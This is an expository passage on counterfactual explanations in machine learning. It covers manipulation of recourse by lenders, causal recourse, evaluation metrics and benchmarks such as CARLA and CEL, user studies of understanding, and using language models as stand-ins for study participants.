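Heuristics can also give the same person different advice on different runs. In *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023) warn that someone may work towards one recommendation and then receive another that makes the effort useless. Their method moves abnormal values to the nearest end of a normal range, so patients with body mass indexes of 40 and 41 get the same target of 24.9. It changes only as many features as necessary. Someone has to supply sensible ranges, and when none exist, the method copies values from a typical example of the desired class.

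### Models that hide cheaper recourse

*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows how a dishonest lender could exploit this instability. The researchers trained neural networks so that a gradient search found equally large changes for two groups. They also learned a small perturbation to add to the favoured group's records, which led the same search to a much closer counterfactual. In their illustration, adding half a year to a man's age gives him advice that is much easier to follow. An auditor who runs the search on the original records sees no difference between men and women.

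On data about crime in American communities, the average change with Wachter and colleagues' method was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others. After the perturbation, the average for the other communities fell to 1.8, about 20 times smaller. The network's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary network. Across both data sets and all four search methods, the perturbation made the changes between 1.8 and 20.1 times smaller.

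Slack and colleagues tested three defences on the crime data:

- Starting the search from a noisy copy of the record cut the advantage to 1.2 times, compared with 20.1 times for the ordinary search, but the network trained for this test was only 75.3% accurate.
- Letting the search change fewer features made the manipulation less effective, with little effect on accuracy.
- Using a network with a quarter of the parameters also helped, but accuracy fell from about 80% to 72%.

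The manipulation depends on a search that misses nearer counterfactuals. If the auditor had a certified optimum for the original record, no search from a perturbed record could find anything closer to the original. Slack and colleagues therefore call for explanations with optimality guarantees. However, their manipulated networks had four layers of 200 units, and an exact solver may not be able to handle networks of that size in a reasonable time.

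A certified optimum doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes how a provider can choose among valid counterfactuals to avoid mentioning a sensitive feature. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) shows that a few realistic but harmful training records can move the model's decision boundary and make recourse harder for one person, a group or everyone.

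### An explanation is not yet advice

Pawelczyk and colleagues distinguish between using a counterfactual to describe the model's boundary near a person and using it to recommend what that person should do. For description, the nearest counterfactual is a good choice even if it is fragile, because it describes the model that made the decision. A recommendation has to work later and be something the person can do.

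Solon Barocas and colleagues found that recommendations based on counterfactual explanations assume that the model stays the same, that the advice has no important effects elsewhere in the person's life, that changes in features correspond to real actions, and that changes in different features can be compared using the training data. Limits on what may change help with the third assumption, but we can't use them to predict what else an action will affect.

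### When one change causes another

Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera addressed this problem with causal recourse. They search for the cheapest action, then use a causal model to work out the record it would produce:

minimise cost(a) subject to f(x after action a) = target class

Suppose the applicant puts 40 cents of every extra dollar she earns into her account. If u stands for everything else that affects her balance, the causal model is

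balance = 0.4 × income + u

Her current figures give u = −$16,000, which stays fixed when her income changes. A raise of $9,375 would increase her balance by $3,750, from $4,000 to $7,750. Her total would then be 2 × $59,375 + 3 × $7,750 = $142,000, so the bank would approve her. In an ordinary counterfactual that changes only her income, she would need a $15,000 raise.

The best action has also changed. If earning a dollar is as hard as saving one, the raise is easier than saving $10,000. An ordinary ℓ1 search would still recommend saving, because it counts the extra savings that follow from the raise as further effort, which brings the total change to her record to $13,125.

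Side effects can also lower her score, for example if she gets the raise by changing jobs and the model gives higher scores for longer employment.

Banks rarely know the true causal model, and Karimi and colleagues later proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing its equations. They proposed methods that aim for a high probability of success instead. If the applicant saves only 10 cents of each extra dollar, the $9,375 raise leaves her more than $8,000 short of the required total.

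### Gaming the model or improving the outcome

The applicant could also borrow $10,000 from her brother, apply for the loan, and return the money the next day. The bank would approve her, but she would be no more likely to repay. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (2023), Gunnar König, Timo Freiesleben and Moritz Grosse-Wentrup call a favourable decision "acceptance" and a favourable change in the real outcome "improvement". They argue that advice should aim for improvement, which for a loan means recommending actions that make repayment more likely. The bank also needs a model that remains accurate after people have acted, so that those who improve are accepted.

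Gaming can undermine the advice. If many applicants borrow money for a day, a high balance predicts repayment less well, and the bank's next model will probably give it less weight. Applicants who spent two years saving may then miss the new threshold. The CONFEX guarantee doesn't cover this case either, because it applies to people who already had such records, and those who change their records to match may behave differently.

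Causal recourse requires knowledge of how a person's circumstances affect one another, but Wachter and colleagues argue that explaining a decision requires no causal model of the world. The explanation concerns only what the classifier does with a record, so "With a balance of $14,000, you would have been approved" is true regardless of how the applicant might have obtained the money. If the bank tells her that saving $10,000 will get her the loan, it is making a prediction, and whether that prediction is correct also depends on what else in her record changes and which model the bank uses when she returns.

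## How counterfactuals are evaluated

Researchers usually judge a method by computed scores, without asking anyone to use the explanations. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review which found that only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with people, and about 7% tested the specific property the method was supposed to improve.

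### The usual scores

| Score | What it usually measures |
|---|---|
| Validity | share of factual inputs for which the method returns a counterfactual in the target class |
| Proximity | distance between the factual input and the counterfactual |
| Sparsity | number or share of features changed |
| Plausibility | distance to the nearest training records, estimated density, or an outlier score |
| Diversity | how far apart the counterfactuals in a set are |
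| Run time | seconds per counterfactual or per batch |

Papers define sparsity differently and don't agree on whether a high score is good. Suppose a counterfactual changes two features out of 20. *FCx* counts the changed features, which gives a sparsity of 2. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of features changed, which is 0.1. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) uses the share left unchanged, which is 0.9, so a higher score is better there. That review also notes that people find a count easier to interpret. A share can make methods look better on data with many features, since two changes out of 100 score 0.02, but the person still has to change two things.

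Diversity can even be a property of a single counterfactual. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) use the word to mean how unrelated the changed features are. By their definition, changing income and blood pressure is probably more diverse than changing income and savings.

### Counting failed searches

Average distance can be misleading if a method sometimes finds nothing. Here are the distances that three invented methods reach on four queries, each of which asks for a counterfactual for one person:

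| Method | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | Average when it succeeds | Within 5% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | fails | fails | 1.5 | 2 of 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 6 | fails | 3 | 3 of 4 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 4.5 | 4 of 4 |

C does at least as well as the other methods on every query. Its average distance is the worst only because it also solves the hard queries. A has the best average, but the ranking reverses in the last column, which counts a failure as a miss, as Pal and colleagues did when they tested DASH.

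Comparing the methods only on the queries that all of them solved would produce a three-way tie and ignore the hard queries. If each failure is instead assigned a large distance, the ranking depends on the distance chosen. With a distance of 10, the averages are 5.75, 4.75 and 4.5, so C comes first. With a distance of 7, they are 4.25, 4 and 4.5, and C comes last again. Reporting validity and distance separately is safer.

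AReS looks for a single change that works for a whole population. Furman and colleagues found that when it succeeded, its counterfactuals were closer than those of two rival methods, but on the Adult income data it succeeded for only 17% of people.

### Circular scores, scaling and tuning

A method tends to do well on the quantity it minimises. When Khouna and colleagues compared two exact methods, both always returned valid counterfactuals at the optimal distance, so running times were more informative than those scores. The choice of score matters more when methods have different aims. Sun and colleagues ran DiCE and Growing Spheres on the Adult data with a linear classifier. DiCE was much sparser, changing 2.2 features on average, compared with 14 for Growing Spheres. But its counterfactuals were less typical, with a median log-likelihood of −24,752, compared with 345 for Growing Spheres.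 A paper that reported only one of these scores could make either method look much better.

The CEL benchmark has a similar problem, because it measures plausibility with the same kind of model that one of its methods, PPCEF, uses to find plausible counterfactuals. Both use a normalising flow, a network that estimates how common an input is. PPCEF does well on this measure. Two of the benchmark's four authors, Furman and Maciej Zięba, also helped develop PPCEF. The result may still be right, but a good score on a different measure of plausibility would be better evidence.

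The way features are scaled can change which method ranks higher on distance. Suppose one method's counterfactual raises our applicant's income by $15,000, and another's raises her balance by $10,000. Many benchmarks divide each change by the feature's range in the data. If incomes span $200,000 and balances span $100,000, the distances are 0.075 and 0.1, so the first method ranks higher. If one customer with a balance of $1 million is then added to the data, the second distance falls to 0.01 and the second method ranks higher.

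Charts can rescale scores further. Maragno and colleagues compared methods on 30 people and rescaled each score to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If 0 marks the worst method in the comparison, validities of 98% and 100% can appear at opposite ends of the chart.

A sparsity score also depends on what counts as a change. Suppose one method raises the applicant's balance by $9,999, her income by $2 and her age by four days, and another raises her balance by $7,000 and her income by $4,500. If we count every change, the first method makes three and the second makes two. If we ignore changes smaller than $100 or one month, the first method makes only one and looks sparser. But the bank approves her only if twice the increase in income plus three times the increase in balance is at least $30,000. Without the extra $2 of income, the first method's total is $29,997, and she is refused.

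Tuning can give one method an unfair advantage. Suppose a search returns a distance that is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, depending on its settings, so the average is 1.5. If the researcher tries ten random settings for each person and keeps the best result, the average drops to about 1.09 with the same method. This is legitimate if users can do it too, but the running time should include all ten attempts, and rival methods should get the same number of attempts.

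### Benchmarks from CARLA to CEL

CARLA, a Python library that Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues released in 2021, was one of the first attempts to make such comparisons consistent. It put several methods, data sets and scores into one framework, and many researchers adopted it. Furman and colleagues object that CARLA let users choose different models, data preparation and constraints, so two papers that used it could report different rankings. RobustX, a 2025 library, covers only tests of robustness.

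CEL, released in July 2026, fixes more of these choices. It has 14 methods and 18 data sets, 13 for classification and five for predicting a number. The data sets range from 178 wines to 93,888 loans. Furman and colleagues divided each data set into five parts and used each in turn for testing. They averaged the main results over logistic regression and a neural network. For methods that explain one classification at a time, they reported these rankings:

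| Score | Best | Worst or weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | CADEX, then PPCEF and CCHVAE | SACE |
| Features changed | DiCE, then CEGP and CADEX | not stated |
| Estimated density | PPCEF and CCHVAE | DiCE and CADEX |
| Average time | CCHVAE, 11.7 s | CEGP, 474.4 s |

CADEX, short for "constrained adversarial examples", produced counterfactuals that were close but less realistic, as one would expect of adversarial examples. CCHVAE searches with a generative model, CEGP is the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise, and SACE builds counterfactuals from existing cases. Most of these methods always produced valid counterfactuals, although CADEX did less well on data with categorical features, and the density-based method of Artelt and Hammer varied most.

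Furman and colleagues conclude that no method is best at everything. They say SACE fits the data most closely, although PPCEF and CCHVAE did best on density. They presumably based the claim about SACE on one of their outlier scores. If so, even the plausibility ranking depends on how plausibility is measured.

For numerical predictions, Wachter and colleagues' method took 7.4 seconds and Spooner and colleagues' Bayesian search took 69.5 seconds, with similar accuracy. Furman and colleagues call Wachter's method the clear choice, but the test used a small, fast model, so the Bayesian method gained little from saving queries.

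Reproducibility studies are also appearing in neighbouring fields. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (*From Top-1 to Top-K*, 2026) reproduce and benchmark counterfactual explanations for recommender systems, such as those that suggest films or products.

### Predicting the model's decisions

One way to find out whether people understand a model is to ask them what it will do next. Warren and colleagues gave 127 participants a simulated app that estimated whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It used the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, length of drinking and whether their stomach was full. Participants predicted the app's answer for 40 people and saw the correct answer each time, along with one of three messages:

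- a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of five (41 participants)
- a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank five units (43 participants)
- a plain statement that John was over the limit (43 participants)

They then made 40 more predictions without feedback. Over both rounds, the three groups got 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% right. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and it amounts to about two extra correct answers out of 40. The paper reports an effect size of d = 0.22 (the difference between two groups in standard deviations), but its printed averages and standard deviations imply about 0.58. The counterfactual group was still not very good at predicting the app, since half of the cases were over the limit and guessing would get about 50% right.

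A 2023 paper by the same three researchers describes two experiments with more than 330 participants in total. In those experiments, counterfactuals improved predictions more than causal explanations or no explanation did, according to *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025).

The type of feature also mattered in the 2022 study. Whichever message they had seen, participants got better in the second round at questions about gender (d = 0.50) and a full stomach (d = 0.39), but not at questions about weight, units or time. The number of values may explain the difference, because gender and stomach had only two each, while the materials contained 36 weights and 60 drinking times. Most search methods, however, treat a change of category much like a change of amount.

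### Closest or plausible counterfactuals

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether realistic counterfactuals help people learn. They used a game from *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), whose first experiment had compared giving players counterfactuals with giving them no explanation. Players feed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves of each of five plants, and the pack grows or shrinks depending on how good the diet is. Players are not told that more of plant 2 helps only if they also choose one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5.

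In a study by Kuhl and colleagues, participants played a 12-round game. After every second round, they saw which choices would have given better results. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, while the other saw counterfactuals that had to be records from the training data, which was the study's definition of plausible. Kuhl and colleagues expected the second group to learn more.

Instead, the first group did better towards the end, with larger packs in round 11 (d = 0.69) and round 12 (d = 1.10), although the groups did not differ significantly over the whole game. Both groups took about the same time to decide and were about equally good at naming the plants that mattered.

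Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual close to the player's own choice may seem more plausible than one from the data. A player who knows nothing about aliens can't tell which diets are common. A loan applicant does know something about incomes and savings, so the result may not carry over to loans. The researchers excluded 26 of the 100 people they recruited, for careless answers or similar reasons, leaving 40 in the first group and 34 in the second. If the plausible counterfactuals led more people to give up, the remaining groups may not be comparable.

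Still, the study gives reason not to assume that a realism constraint helps everyone. It may help someone who wants to act on the advice but slow down someone who is trying to learn how the model works.

### Satisfaction and understanding

People's ratings of an explanation do not show whether they understood the model. The two groups in the alien game performed differently but rated the usefulness of the feedback almost identically (3.70 and 3.64). In Warren and colleagues' study, the counterfactual group did not predict the app's output significantly better than the causal group, but it was more satisfied (d = 0.76) and trusted the app more (d = 0.88). People who received no explanation also gave slightly higher ratings than the causal group, though the difference was not significant.

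Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of an app that recommended insulin doses. People who saw explanations in the form of contrasting rules said they understood the app better, but they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar gap for a language model that explained its own answers. With the explanations, the average confidence of 28 participants rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while the accuracy of their predictions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

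People can also understand an explanation and still dislike it. Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 206 people to rate 30 counterfactuals on eight qualities, and kept the answers from 196. The average score was 4.82 out of 6 for understanding the wording but only 3.02 for overall satisfaction. Some of the counterfactuals deliberately recommended unrealistic or unfair changes, so a low satisfaction score could mean that people had understood them.

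### Are fewer changes easier to understand?

Papers on sparse counterfactuals often assume that changing fewer features makes a counterfactual easier to interpret. Verma and colleagues write that others have argued for this, while Sadiku and colleagues write that studies have shown it. Sadiku and colleagues cite two works in support, including the DiCE paper, which evaluated its method without human participants. *FCx*, from September 2026, still gives interpretability as a reason to change as few features as possible.

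Some researchers build the assumption into the score itself. Bender and colleagues measure what they call understandability with a formula for sparsity:

(√n − ℓ1/ℓ2) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the length of the list of numbers that represents an image, and ℓ1 and ℓ2 are the two distances between the original and altered lists. If only one number changes, ℓ1 and ℓ2 are equal and the score is 1. If all the numbers change by the same amount, the score is 0. With three numbers, the change (0, 3, 0) scores 1 and (1, 1.5, 0) scores about 0.47. The formula measures how concentrated a change is, but it doesn't measure whether people find concentrated changes easier to understand.

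The evidence from user studies is mixed. In a study that Warren and colleagues review, people judged counterfactuals for concreteness, relevance and coherence, and seemed to prefer those with three or four changes. In another study, people took longer and found the task harder when a system's rules were more complicated, but they were almost as accurate. Domnich and colleagues asked people to rate explanations from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), and the average rating was −0.26, slightly on the simple side.

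Choudhury and colleagues asked 20 people to choose between pairs of suggestions for getting a loan. The participants picked the sparser suggestion about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. This supports the idea that people prefer sparsity, but they may have chosen fewer changes because they looked like less work.

None of these studies varied only the number of changed features and then measured how well people could predict the model's output. Such a test would have to hold the total size of the change constant and use equally familiar features. Until someone runs it, it seems reasonable to avoid explanations with 20 changes, but there is little reason to think people will understand a model better from one change than from three.

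### Do computed scores predict human judgement?

Liedeker and colleagues used the method of Van Looveren and Klaise to generate counterfactuals for mushrooms (edible or poisonous), obesity levels and heart disease. The search succeeded for 42% to 50% of the test records. The researchers selected 85 of the resulting counterfactuals and asked 167 people to rate 12 each for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

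The researchers compared the average ratings with seven computed scores, including distance, the number of changes and closeness to the training data. Across all 85 counterfactuals, six of the scores had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 with overall quality. The seventh, the trust score, had a correlation of 0.31. It divides a counterfactual's distance from the nearest records of any other class by its distance from the nearest records of its own class.

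The results also differed between data sets. For mushrooms, the number and size of the changes correlated negatively with several ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. Most correlations were positive for obesity, and none was significant for heart disease. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity.

That conclusion depends on the direction of the rating scale. On the questionnaire, 1 meant "Definitely Yes" and 4 meant "Definitely No", so a low number was a good rating. The paper does not mention reversing the scale, and its average ratings seem to use the original direction. If the correlations do too, people actually preferred more changes for mushrooms. The overall correlations are weak in either case.

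Combining the scores did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven scores with several prediction methods, and most did worse on new counterfactuals than guessing the average rating. The example they examine most closely is satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. There, the best combination explained 33% of the variation, and adding more scores made the predictions worse.

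The study used only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per data set, so it could not reliably detect correlations below about 0.5. Raters also often disagreed, which limits how well any score could predict their average rating. The study is therefore good evidence against using these scores instead of asking people, but it doesn't rule out a moderate correlation.

A single distance measure may also fail because people differ in which changes they find difficult. In the pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants chose between pairs of suggestions. One suggestion in each pair was closer by ordinary distance, and the other was closer after the researchers had weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. Participants chose the weighted option only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, so expert weights can be worse than none. One participant said they would rather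 move from a private employer to a government job than ask for a smaller loan.

In a second study, 41 people each made 25 choices, from which the researchers estimated each person's weights. On another day, the same people chose between a suggestion that was closer by their own weights and one that was closer by ordinary distance, and they picked the first 80.2% of the time. Participants also had limits on the changes they would consider. One ruled out raising a credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments. Rounding the numbers made no difference, with people choosing the rounded values 50.6% of the time.

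Choudhury and colleagues combined the limits and weights in a model that rejects any suggestion beyond a person's limits and then picks the closest of the rest. The model predicted 27 of 32 choices (84%), but they had developed it from the same data, and all the loan applications were imaginary. A bank could still use the idea fairly easily by asking applicants what they are willing to change before it runs the search.

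The participants in these studies may not resemble typical applicants either. In the study by Liedeker and colleagues, 78% had a higher-education degree. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactuals that give a range of values instead of a single value, which could address the problem of applicants overshooting the stated figure. Almost all of its 236 participants had at least a bachelor's degree.

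### Language models in place of people

Because user studies are slow and expensive, some researchers have tried replacing the participants with language models. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven models. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but some matched people better than others, and the results depended on settings such as whether a model had access to its earlier answers.

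Domnich and colleagues instead trained models on the ratings they had collected to classify each average rating as low, medium or high. Without training, GPT-4 was right 63% of the time. After training, the best models reached 85%. However, a model could have been trained on a counterfactual's rating for one quality and then tested on its rating for another, and most of the ratings were correlated. When the test used only new counterfactuals, the best result was 81%.

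Accuracy on individual qualities varied widely around that average. On new counterfactuals, the best model was right about satisfaction 88% of the time. It was right about trust, meaning whether people believed the advice would work, only 50% of the time, no better than before training. It was always right about understandability, but no counterfactual averaged below 3.92 out of 6 on that quality, so "low" was never the correct answer. The test also covered only six new counterfactuals.

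*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) criticises the study by Bombassei De Bona and colleagues for using a single experiment and models that were already behind the best available. It uses five studies of explanations to test whether 14 newer models rank the explanations in the same order as people do. A model can do this without matching people's exact ratings. If people give two explanations 4.0 and 3.6, a model that adds 0.5 to both still ranks them correctly, but one that adds 0.5 only to the second reverses the order. Small differences between methods, which researchers often want to measure, are therefore the hardest to test with a language model.

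*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that language models can complement human participants but cannot replace them. The models seem most useful for finding confusing wording before a study begins. They are less suitable for testing whether an explanation teaches people anything, because their training may already have covered how alcohol affects the body or what banks look for in a borrower. Their correct predictions would then be weak evidence of what a person could learn from the same explanation.
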